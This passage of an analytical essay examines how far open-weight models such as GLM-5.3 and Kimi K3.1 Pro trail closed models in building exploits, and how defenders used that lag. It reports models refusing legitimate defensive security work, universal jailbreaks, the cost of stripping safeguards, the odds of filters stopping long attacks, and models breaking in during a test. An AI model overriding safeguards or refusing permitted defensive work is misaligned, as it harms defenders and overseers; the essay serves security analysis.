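The blogger solresol's list has different stages. It starts with specialist systems built around a model, which can have a capability before any general model does, and ends with ordinary office computers. Another option is to wait for the first known attack, but by then the warning time is over. An attack can also be hard to interpret. In August, Axios reported that researchers at Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so that finding alone doesn't show that the attackers used open weights.

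### Equal scores and unequal access

A benchmark score measures what a model can do under the conditions the tester sets. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models whose outer safeguards were off, as in the later tests of Kimi K3, so the closed models' scores are for versions of those models that most people can't use.

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that have both legitimate and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it. Someone making the same requests would have got more help from GLM-5.2, even though SaferAI judged it a few months behind in capability. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the most capable models are not necessarily the ones that pose the most risk.

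The test does not show how Opus 4.7 would have responded to someone trying to get around its refusals. The refusals also kept SaferAI from getting a complete hacking score for Opus 4.7, which makes its estimate of how far GLM-5.2 trails that model in hacking less certain.

SaferAI's result also seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. The wording of the tasks probably explains the difference. The model never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks, which stated no malicious purpose, and an attacker can also leave out the purpose.

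Refusals can keep a capability from defenders as well. Axios reported that safeguards stopped leading American models from helping Hugging Face investigate a breach that involved OpenAI's models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A defender in that position has to wait for an open-weight model with the capability, which attackers get on the same day.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, but people couldn't run a model of that level without a developer's controls until Moonshot released the weights in November.

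### What published weights can become

The date of a download can be misleading, because people can train open-weight models further. A developer first trains a base model, mostly by having it predict text, and then teaches it in post-training to follow instructions, use tools and carry out long tasks. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training".

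In Z.ai's own tests, the ExploitBench score more than doubled, and the number of ExploitGym's 869 tasks solved within six hours rose from 39 to 130. The score on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, rose much less, from 77.2% to 84.5%.

Anthropic's tests also found a large improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks based on open-source software, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 had a 4% chance of success on each task, it would fail all 100 less than 2% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for its score.

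The potential for these skills was therefore already in weights that anyone could download on June 16, 59 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. A latent capability is an ability that a model does not yet show but that further training can bring out at far lower cost than training a new model from scratch. The June weights already included Z.ai's earlier post-training, but other developers could have trained them further.

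Few others could probably have matched Z.ai's result. Axios reports that the company had GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, and another group would need similar environments, computing power and people who know how to run the training. A rival AI company or a well-funded state agency might manage this, but an ordinary criminal group probably could not. By comparison, Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

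June 16 is the earliest date an outsider could have started from those weights. The capability probably arrived later, because even a capable group would have needed time to do the training. The 59 days between the two models are a poor estimate of that time, since Z.ai may have started before it published GLM-5.2.

Latent capability makes tests of released models less reassuring. CAISI published its ExploitBench result for GLM-5.2 on July 8, and 37 days later Z.ai announced a model with the same base that scored more than twice as high. Testing the model as released was the right way to find out what most users could do with it that month, but the result was only a lower limit on the capability someone could develop from the weights.

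Testers can look for latent capability by training a model towards the dangerous skill, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before release. Such tests can still miss skills that better training methods would bring out later. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's hacking skills developed faster than it had expected as it scaled up post-training. An outside tester with less computing power is unlikely to predict such gains much better than the developer.

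### The cost of running a model

People who download a model also need hardware to run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The range comes from four measures of general capability. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

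Epoch AI does not seem to have updated this estimate. Its list of findings on open-weight models has newer entries on the general lag and on hacking, but none on consumer hardware.

One forecast suggests that the lag is now much longer. In a mid-2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090, the card in Epoch AI's example, would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in late 2027. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. If both are right, consumer hardware will reach GPT-5.2's level almost two years after its release, whereas Epoch AI's 2025 range implies that this would happen between June and December 2026. Osman calls his forecast conservative, which could explain part of the difference, and optimisation for benchmarks could explain some of the rest.

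Osman's forecast is about a future, more efficient model, because the current ones are far too large for a gaming card. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. At four bits each, they would take up about 377 GB, and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so holding the weights alone would take 12 cards. Smaller models are more practical. jyn estimates in *a year to fix security* that running a "flash" model from the GLM family takes $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware.

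Attackers can also rent computing power. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 attacked six recent releases of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published fixes for security flaws but had not yet sent them to users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built attacks that could read any file on the computer of someone who just opened a web page. Each working exploit cost about $1,000 in computing.

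A criminal group with $1,000 and the skill to set up such a run could afford to use GLM-5.3 as soon as the weights came out. Lower prices would mainly add attackers with less money and let existing ones try more targets. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If hacking follows the same trend, an exploit that costs $1,000 now will cost $100 to $200 in a year.

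Someone who runs a model at home on consumer hardware leaves no payment records from renting servers and doesn't depend on a company that can close their account. The spread of a capability to gaming cards matters most for attackers who have little money or who particularly want to avoid leaving traces.

### Dates for GLM-5.3

The table below applies these definitions to the exploit-building skills that Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 share. It gives the time available to defenders who had access to Mythos Preview from April 7 and to those who had to wait for the public release of Fable 5 on June 9. These times hold only if both groups could start work on the day they got access and the safeguards on Fable 5 did not hinder that work.

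| Event treated as arrival | Date | Days from April 7 | Days from June 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2's weights come out, with the same base model | June 16, 2026 | 70 | 7 |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives selected partners access | August 14, 2026 | 129 | 66 |
| Z.ai's two-week hold on the weights ends | August 28, 2026 | 143 | 80 |
| Epoch AI publishes the $1,000 Firefox exploits | October 29, 2026 | 205 | 142 |
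| A gaming card can run a model with these skills, if Epoch AI's 2025 range applies | October 2026 to April 2027 | 183–365 | 120–302 |

Suppose an organisation needs 100 days to find and repair the flaws in its software. If it started on April 7, it would finish 43 days before the end of Z.ai's hold but 30 days after GLM-5.2's weights came out. If it started on June 9, it would finish 20 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out but well before Epoch AI published its experiments. The same repairs can therefore be early or late, depending on how arrival is defined.

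August 28 is the best single date for criminals who can use a model but not train one. A date closer to June 16 is better for a state with its own AI researchers. The October publication date is too late in either case, because the attack was possible as soon as GLM-5.3 could be downloaded. The public learned from Epoch AI's result how little the attack cost, about two months after attackers could have started using it.

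Barry found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 by comparing test scores. That is longer than the 143 days to the end of the hold, but it does not depend on when defenders could use a closed model.

The bottom row is the least certain. Epoch AI's range describes general benchmarks in 2025, and the ability to build exploits may be harder to fit into a small model. If Osman's slower forecast is more accurate, a model with this level of skill would first run on a gaming card around 2028. Very few defenders should plan on that date, since it matters only for attackers who can't or won't rent a server.

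### When closed safeguards fail

A serious objection to using the download date is that closed models' safeguards can fail too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its refusals on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic has also documented hackers using its closed models in real operations.

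Attackers can choose whichever model is easiest to misuse, so the arrival date should be:

arrival = the earlier of the date a poorly guarded closed model reaches the capability and the date an open-weight model does

One developer's good safeguards therefore gain little time if a competitor offers the same capability with poor ones. Anthropic found that safeguards differed when it compared GLM-5.3 with Claude. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that could make such comparisons more systematic, because it includes a test of whether models' refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. Its results will be more useful for closed models, because an attacker can remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether.

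A jailbroken closed model is also less dependable for an attacker than a downloaded copy, because the developer can fix the weakness, ban the account or withdraw the model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private access to a somewhat weaker model is the greater danger, because criminals could use it throughout an operation, with teams of AI agents breaking into networks and extending their access. Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its models show that hackers did get useful work out of closed models, but Anthropic could detect this only because the requests went through its systems.

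A closed developer has many more chances to stop a long attack than a short one. ExploitBench allows a model up to 300 rounds of interaction to build an exploit. If the developer's filters had an independent 1% chance of stopping the model in each round, only about 5% of 300-round attempts would finish. Real filters don't behave so regularly, and a good jailbreak may defeat them every time.

An attacker may need only a few answers to get some kinds of biological advice, so a jailbreak that works for one afternoon could be enough. The objection is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking. Defenders against biological misuse should date the capability's arrival from the first closed model that has both the capability and weak safeguards, even if its developer later fixes them, because the attacker can keep the answers.

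## What makes the lag shrink or grow

Most developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than the companies at the frontier, yet they trail by months rather than years. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the open-weight developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

The essay considers three ways for a poorer company to keep up. It can find better methods itself, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. These shorten the lag only if they help followers more than leaders, since a method that halves everyone's costs doesn't narrow a tenfold gap in computing power. Epoch AI concludes that followers probably can't make up the whole difference, though it admits the evidence is limited.

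### Computing power and export controls

The computing power needed to reach a given capability falls as methods improve, so a follower with a fixed budget gets there eventually. A rough estimate of the delay is:

delay in years = log(leader's computing power ÷ follower's) / log(yearly fall in the computing power needed)

Researchers disagree about how much the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that it falls about 60-fold, which would put a developer with a tenfold compute disadvantage just under seven months behind. If it falls only tenfold, the delay is a year. One reader objected that the 60-fold figure depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models look far more efficient by comparison.

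Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The average is close to the 60-fold estimate, but DeepSeek's R1 shows how loose the formula is. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, although the o1 figure is a guess. R1 still came out about four months after o1-preview. The formula assumes steady progress, but reasoning training was a sudden and unusually large gain that other companies could copy.

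US export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and Chinese chipmakers are behind. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Companies can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to the controls.

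In April 2026 Epoch AI's best guess was that the gap in capability had not changed much because the gap in overall computing power hadn't either. It thought American data-centre construction could soon widen both. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, was surprised that the leaders' extra resources had given them so little advantage. One possible reason is that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so each equal gain takes several times as much computing power as the last.

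### Published methods and talent

Followers can save most of the cost of a discovery by waiting for someone else to make it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because a company can then assign people to work on it with less risk.

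Copying still takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders keep improving. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't eliminated their need for research.

Leaders can copy too, and open-weight developers make this easy by publishing their methods. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Lambert thinks Chinese developers still have one advantage because they deliberately share ideas and build on one another's work. American companies' secrets spread more haphazardly, when employees talk to friends after work.

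The leaders probably have an advantage in talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. But Chinese companies have very good researchers too. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Kimi's success was largely due to talent, infrastructure and resources, and she played down the role of distillation.

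### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to distil theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba as well. In September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

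*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, lists Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Claude: at least 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts, and Anthropic competes with these companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called similar allegations by US agencies groundless and said distillation was common practice, including among American companies.

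The alleged volumes are large enough to matter. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. For comparison, one dataset used to train the open model Olmo 3 to follow instructions had 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's share was too small to have had much effect.

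How much a company gains from distillation depends on the skill. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, which needs broader scientific knowledge, it scored 62.1%, against R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI infers from patchy evidence that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broad capabilities several-fold, and by much more for narrow ones. If a dangerous skill is narrow, defenders may therefore have less warning time.

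If distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs by two-thirds, then under the formula above, losing distillation would add about three months to the lag at the 60-fold rate and almost six months at the tenfold rate.

The real effect is probably smaller, because followers have substitutes for distillation. American companies pay experts to write solutions. China also has plenty of such experts, but *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese companies distil mainly because it is cheaper. Its author works at Zyphra, which distils models itself. The essay also argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning. In that stage the model must make its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek trained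 one version of R1 this way without any distilled examples, and it worked, though less efficiently.

Developers can still rely on leading labs' models when they train with reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and such grades can serve as the reward in training.

The pattern across companies also suggests that distillation helps but isn't decisive. Anthropic attributes over eight times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot has the best open-weight model. Z.ai, which made GLM-5.3, is not among the four companies in SCSP's count, though it may have distilled without Anthropic noticing. Evidence that distillation helps comes from ByteDance, which reportedly banned it in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Epoch AI also guesses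 that ByteDance's Doubao Pro performs poorly for the computing power that went into it.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Fable 5 had been public for 37 days when Moonshot launched K3, so any such training must have come very late in K3's development.

Distillation could also make the lag look shorter than it is. An April 2026 White House memo said that distilled models seem comparable to the originals on select benchmarks but don't reproduce their full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking skills. GLM-5.3 supports Lebovic's view, since it matched Mythos Preview at building exploits even though the public never had access to Mythos Preview.

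SCSP, which wants to stop unauthorised distillation, concedes that benchmark scores cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering. Distillation probably shortens the lag by some weeks or a few months, and by less for skills that depend heavily on reinforcement learning.

### Further training of existing models

Developers no longer need a new base model for every large improvement, which shortens the wait between open-weight releases. Two examples are GLM-5.3, which followed GLM-5.2 after 59 days, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which launched 99 days after K3. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3's base and gave it much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026). Between the two Kimi models, the lag on the Progress Index at the release of the weights fell from 95 days to 64.

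This kind of training takes less computing power than training a new model from scratch, but it still takes a lot, mostly to generate the model's attempts. A chip shortage therefore slows followers here too, though they can concentrate the chips they have on a few skills. Lambert expected open-weight models to stay closest to closed ones in coding, where public code is plentiful and a program can check the results, and much of hacking has the same advantages.

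### Decisions to publish or withhold

The lag also depends on which companies publish their weights, and their policies change. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but by early 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next model closed. It has since published the weights of a model called Muse Spark Open. Baidu switched to open weights after DeepSeek released R1, while Alibaba has recently moved towards closed releases.

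Publishing a model's weights can make commercial sense for a company short of chips, because other firms then run the model on their own machines. The company can use the licence to collect some of those firms' revenue. Kimi K3's licence requires hosting services that earn more than $20 million to sign a separate agreement (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*).

Lambert's timeline of important open-weight releases has four entries for the first ten months of 2026, all from Z.ai or Moonshot. So few companies are at the front that one company's decision can change the lag by months. If Moonshot had withheld the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag Raschka measured on December 3 could have been as long as 177 days (the figure for Amazon Ergo) instead of 93.

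A developer can also withhold a single skill. According to Maier, Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. AISI still found that the model matched Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks, and further training might restore its ability to write exploits.

When closed developers withhold a model, competitors can't distil it, which slows them down. But a longer wait before release also makes the published lag look shorter. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American companies could hide about another month of their lead.

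### A constant lag with a faster frontier

If the lag stays the same in months while the frontier speeds up, defenders have the same time to prepare for a larger jump in capability. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training, according to Epoch AI. A six-month lag covers 7 points at the faster pace and 3 at the slower one. On scaling01's trend line for Anthropic alone, which rises by 25 points a year, it covers 12.5.

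Mythos Preview was a sudden jump of this kind. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic made about six months of normal progress in two months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* places the model around seven months ahead of the trend on hacking benchmarks.

Mythos Preview's lead over the trend could have given defenders much more time. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, as in the old trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027, 11 to 14 months after its limited release. But GLM-5.3 matched it at building exploits less than five months after that release. Open-weight developers had also made a jump, so a closed model far ahead of the trend won't necessarily stay ahead for longer.

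### Forecasts that have come due

In June 2026, Doubleword forecast that the lag would reach zero around December 3. It got that date by fitting a straight line to the lags on the Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Doubleword didn't take the forecast very seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks was flat at just under five months.

Raschka's figure for the lag on the day itself is 93 days, or about three months, which is closer to the flat average than to zero. But it comes from the Progress Index, so it is not a direct test of either line.

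On the Intelligence Index itself, the forecast looked accurate for a few weeks. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 when it launched in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. By December 4 it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, as EconoTimes reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Mozilla had observed in September that the gap "resets every release cycle", which a straight line cannot capture. A straight line would also have put open-weight models ahead of closed ones from the day after the forecast date, though there was no reason to expect this.

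Other forecasts estimated when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, published in April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, predicted that they would catch up at finding software flaws in about six months. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* expected 6 to 18 months to pass between a capability appearing inside a closed lab and being reproduced in the open. In July, scaling01 extrapolated the ECI trends of Moonshot, Z.ai and Chinese developers as a group.

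| Forecast | Expected match | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stamos, in Platformer (finding flaws) | about October 2026 | GLM-5.3, weights out by early September |
| Interconnects (capabilities in general) | August 2026 to August 2027, from internal access | GLM-5.3 for exploits, by early September |
| scaling01, Moonshot's trend | December 23, 2026 (November 7 to February 22) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 4 |
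| scaling01, Z.ai's trend | December 31, 2026 (October 24 to April 21) | none yet on general capability |
| scaling01, all Chinese models | March 7, 2027 (December 28 to June 18) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 4 |

Stamos's forecast was about a month too late, if GLM-5.3's results are a fair guide to its ability to find flaws. The Interconnects range was only just right for exploits, because GLM-5.3 arrived about six months after Anthropic's employees got Mythos Preview. scaling01's central dates were probably seven weeks to four months too late. This comparison is looser because it relies on Kimi K3.1 Pro having passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and on Fable 5 being about as capable as Mythos Preview.

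Interconnects also expected that most attackers couldn't afford to run such a model. It guessed, with a warning that the numbers were rough, that an open equivalent might have 8 trillion parameters and need around 100 high-end chips, at $10,000 a day. GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth as many parameters. A developer that wants one skill doesn't have to copy the whole model, so the size of the closed model is a poor guide to what attackers will need.

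The forecasts mostly overestimated how much time defenders would have, though they all concern a single closed model. AISI's latest tests suggest that the lag for hacking in general has "broadly held" at around four to seven months.

### What could change the lag next

The lag would reach zero fastest if a frontier developer published the weights of its best model, or if someone stole and leaked them. A pause in frontier progress would also close the lag, but more slowly. Cloutier and colleagues say the frontier rose little above GPT-4's level before the first reasoning models, mostly because OpenAI focused on making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of smarter. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o, the last closed model of that period. Lambert thinks open-weight models could also take the lead after a fundamental innovation, such as one that cut the cost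 of training a hundredfold.

The lag would grow if the leading companies had more computing power. It would also grow after another advance as large as reasoning, at least until others worked out how to copy it. Leading companies can also use their strongest models to speed up their own research before anyone else has access to them. Epoch AI expects this to matter more over the next few years, and it could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

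The lag would grow fastest if Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing weights. That would not necessarily give defenders more time. If either company offered an equally capable model as a hosted service with weak safeguards, attackers could start using it just as early.

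## What was done between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The lag ended 143 days later, on August 28, when Z.ai stopped withholding the weights of GLM-5.3, which is about as good at building exploits. Defenders' use of this lag is better documented than their use of any other.

Large software companies used the time to find and repair flaws much faster than before. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, got more reports than they could handle and had repaired only a few hundred of the flaws by early September. No catastrophe occurred in the first two months after GLM-5.3's release, but it is hard to say how much the repairs contributed to that.

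### Who had access

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations whose software many others depend on. It began with twelve technology partners, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase among them. By May 22 the programme had about 50 partners, and Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

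Starting with large suppliers makes sense because when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Organisations outside Glasswing could still benefit, as long as they installed updates promptly.

But a supplier's update doesn't help an organisation find flaws in software it wrote itself, or investigate a break-in. For either, most organisations had to use public models, whose safeguards often block security work. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, on a test of 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task for ordinary customers and 46 for security teams that Anthropic had approved for defensive work. For teams approved to carry out simulated attacks, it blocked none and completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards.

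Anthropic opened these levels of access to more applicants on October 6, 39 days after Z.ai's hold ended. It had started a smaller version of the scheme by May.

OpenAI had its own programme for defenders, Daybreak. In June it made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more capable and more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Even so, the think tank ORF Middle East says a few hundred organisations have been approved to use the most capable American hacking models. It objects that nobody choosing them can know who will be attacked next.

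Hugging Face had to turn to GLM-5.2 after a break-in. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that two of its models had broken in during an internal test.

Defenders who use a hosted model also depend on the service staying available. Access to Anthropic's models was interrupted in June 2026, the month GLM-5.2 came out. Each day of lost access leaves a defender with one less day of warning time, but doesn't affect anyone running downloaded weights.

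### What the 10,000 flaws amount to

*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on May 22, reports that after about a month, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

Daily Security Review wrongly places these flaws in open-source projects, which Anthropic scanned separately. This makes the repairs look much worse than they were, because the 97 flaws that maintainers had patched by May 22 came from the open-source scan, not from the partners' 10,000. Anthropic's update gives no total for the partners' repairs.

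Some partners did report results. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included more than five times the usual number of patches in its latest release. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

Mozilla's record is the clearest because it includes repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

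Early access to the model explains only part of this improvement. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes it both to much more capable models and to engineers who became much better at directing them and filtering out false reports. The engineers' improved skills would have helped with public models too.

Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing between April and July, and another 5,500 from its open-source scanning up to October. It said more than 33,000 of them were of high or critical severity so far. The Glasswing figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

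The severity ratings are probably too high. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for open-source flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If the partners relied on Claude's ratings and would have downgraded the same proportion themselves, about 5,600 of their 10,000 serious flaws would remain.

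That is still a large number, but the number of flaws found can't show how safe the software now is, because nobody knows how many remain and an attacker may need only one.

### Why open-source repairs were slow

Anthropic had Mythos Preview scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Under its review process, a person at Anthropic or one of six security firms reproduced a flaw, reassessed its severity, checked whether a fix already existed and wrote a report for the maintainers. Some maintainers asked for findings without this review, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 unreviewed findings by May 22. Either way, the maintainers had to write a patch, and users had to install it.

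Most findings were still awaiting review, disclosure or a patch by May 22. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious, meaning high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Based on those results, Anthropic expected the scan to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. It had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

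One of the repaired flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to identify websites, and so set up a convincing copy of a bank's site.

Anthropic explained the small number of patches by saying that maintainers had not had the reports for long, that some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and that many were overloaded. Several were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

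Companies that own their code could move faster because they didn't have to wait for a volunteer. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using the public model Claude Opus 4.7, without needing Mythos Preview.

Serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. That average covers only bugs that had already been patched, so it leaves out the slower ones. Users then need time to install the update, and the industry convention is for finders to wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. Together, these periods total 59 days, so a maintainer needed the report by about June 30 for the patch for a typical flaw to be widely installed by August 28.

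Most of the findings missed that date by a long way. Garrity calculated that fewer than a tenth had reached a maintainer by early September. The table below shows Anthropic's totals from its dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026), from Garrity's September article, and from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity.

| Date (2026) | Possible flaws found | Known to be fixed | Marked as duplicates |
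|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 97 | – |
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard | 2 |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 217 in the ledger | about 1,670 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the figure of 217 as what the project had achieved in seven months. That can't be right, since Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that in one version of Firefox. The number comes from a public ledger of open-source findings that Anthropic updates rarely and in bulk. Anthropic's dashboard showed twice that number two months earlier, and Garrity has traced 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) to Anthropic's work.

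Even the higher figures are small compared with the number of flaws to be fixed. The dashboard's count of fixes rose from 97 to 421 in about 15 weeks, or roughly 21 a week. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to repair the 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic expected from the projects it had scanned by May.

Duplicates, which are findings that somebody else had already reported, rose from two to about 1,670 in two months. This is partly good news, since a flaw that another researcher has reported may well be fixed by now. But if other researchers are finding the same flaws as Anthropic, attackers with a good model can too, including flaws that Anthropic has not reported.

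The quality of the reports may also be falling. In October Anthropic launched an opt-in scanning service for projects that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. They had yet to assess the other nine.

VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability information, and Garrity has doubted Glasswing's claims from the start. The security expert Bruce Schneier is also suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the programme a fantastic public relations move and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust figures they can't check. Anthropic withholds details because they would help attackers while users are still unprotected. That is a fair reason, but it means outsiders can't yet say how much safer the partners' software has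 become.

### Warnings in June

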